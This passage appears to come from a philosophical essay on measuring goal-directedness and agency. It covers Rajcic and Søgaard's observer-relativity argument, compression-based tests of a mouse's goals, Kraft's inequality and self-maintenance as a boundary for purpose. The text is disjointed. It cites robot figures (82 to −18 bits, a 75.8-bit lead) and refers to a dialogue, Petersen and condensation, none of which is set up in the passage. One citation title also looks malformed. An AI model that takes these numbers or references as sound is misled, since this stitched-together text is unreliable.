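Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a model fits a system, and that several interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts well. One of their objections concerns how finely to specify a goal. A mouse that goes to some cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. If the cheese is the only yellow thing in the maze, the mouse might be looking for something yellow.

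New tests can separate some of these goals. For example, an observer could put a yellow block in one corner and leave another corner empty. If "yellow" predicts that the mouse will go to the block and "cheese" predicts either corner with equal probability, each visit to the block takes 1 bit less to describe under "yellow". After 200 visits the difference is 200 bits, which a shift of 100 bits can't reverse. But some distinctions will always remain untested, and for those the choice between goals depends on which one the observer can state more briefly.

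Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained other classifiers to identify the task from a network's weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that networks don't encode goals directly, though they concede that the classifiers may be at fault. The networks only sorted points into classes, so the result is weak evidence about systems that plan or act.

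Work from 2026 is divided on this question. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects to modelling agents from outside, because the result may vary with how much agency the observer assumes. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) accepts that agenthood depends on what one treats as outside the system, how coarsely one describes it and over what period. It denies that this dependence is an arbitrary effect of observing, and compares systems only under the same choices. This precaution is sensible, since making the planner 100 bits longer reduces the saving from 82 bits to −18 for a perfect robot and from 6.2 to −93.8 for a robot with ten wrong moves, but the perfect robot stays 75.8 bits ahead.

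*DiFrisco and Gawne response* defends the view that agency is a genuine property of organisms. It compares agency to phase transitions, which are real even though they arise from interactions between molecules. When water freezes, for example, its density and stiffness both change, so people who measure different things agree that it has frozen. Agency would be real in a similar way if many independent choices of frame led to the same answer.

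### Which answers depend on the choices

Some conclusions about purpose hold under any reasonable choice, but others do not.

| Conclusion | Does it hold under every reasonable choice? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's moves lead to the target from every cell | Yes | Anyone can follow the paths |
| A rock's purpose is not "to be exactly this rock" | Yes | Stating the goal takes as many bits as describing the rock |
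| The robot is an agent and not a device containing a planner | No | The two descriptions differ by a limited number of bits |
| A thermostat wants the room to be at 20 °C | No | The rule and the goal are about equally simple |
| A hammer is for driving nails | No | The observer has to know about nails |

"Reasonable" has to exclude a machine that somebody designed around a particular rock or robot. One simple way to do this is to fix the machine before looking at the system. By Kraft's inequality, no machine has more than 2^46 programs of 46 bits or fewer, but there are 2^128 possible lists of moves. On any machine chosen in advance, a random list therefore has at most a 1 in 2^82 chance of having a description at least 82 bits shorter. A saving that large is very strong evidence of a pattern, whichever machine was chosen. Finding no saving is much weaker evidence that there is no pattern,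 because the machine may just have no short way to express it. Showing that a pattern is a goal still requires a comparison with goal-free descriptions and some limit on computing time.

A principled restriction on background knowledge would have to specify whose knowledge counts and test that knowledge against new observations, so that nobody could add facts just to support a favoured purpose. A rule based on what is most useful to know would reintroduce the observer's own purposes, as the list of questions does in condensation.

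The boundary might come from the system itself. *A Matter of Time* (2026) bases agency on living systems that keep rebuilding the structures they depend on, and makes the timescale of the description explicit. A cell renews its membrane, so what it maintains helps determine where it ends, whereas a hammer maintains nothing. In the dialogue, Petersen similarly distinguishes things whose functions benefit the system they belong to from things that have functions only because of someone else's intentions. A rule like this would assign the heart's purpose to the animal and the hammer's to the people who use it, which is close to what Petersen says most philosophers already think. Under the same rule, a machine that pursues a target skilfully but never repairs itself would have no purpose of its own.
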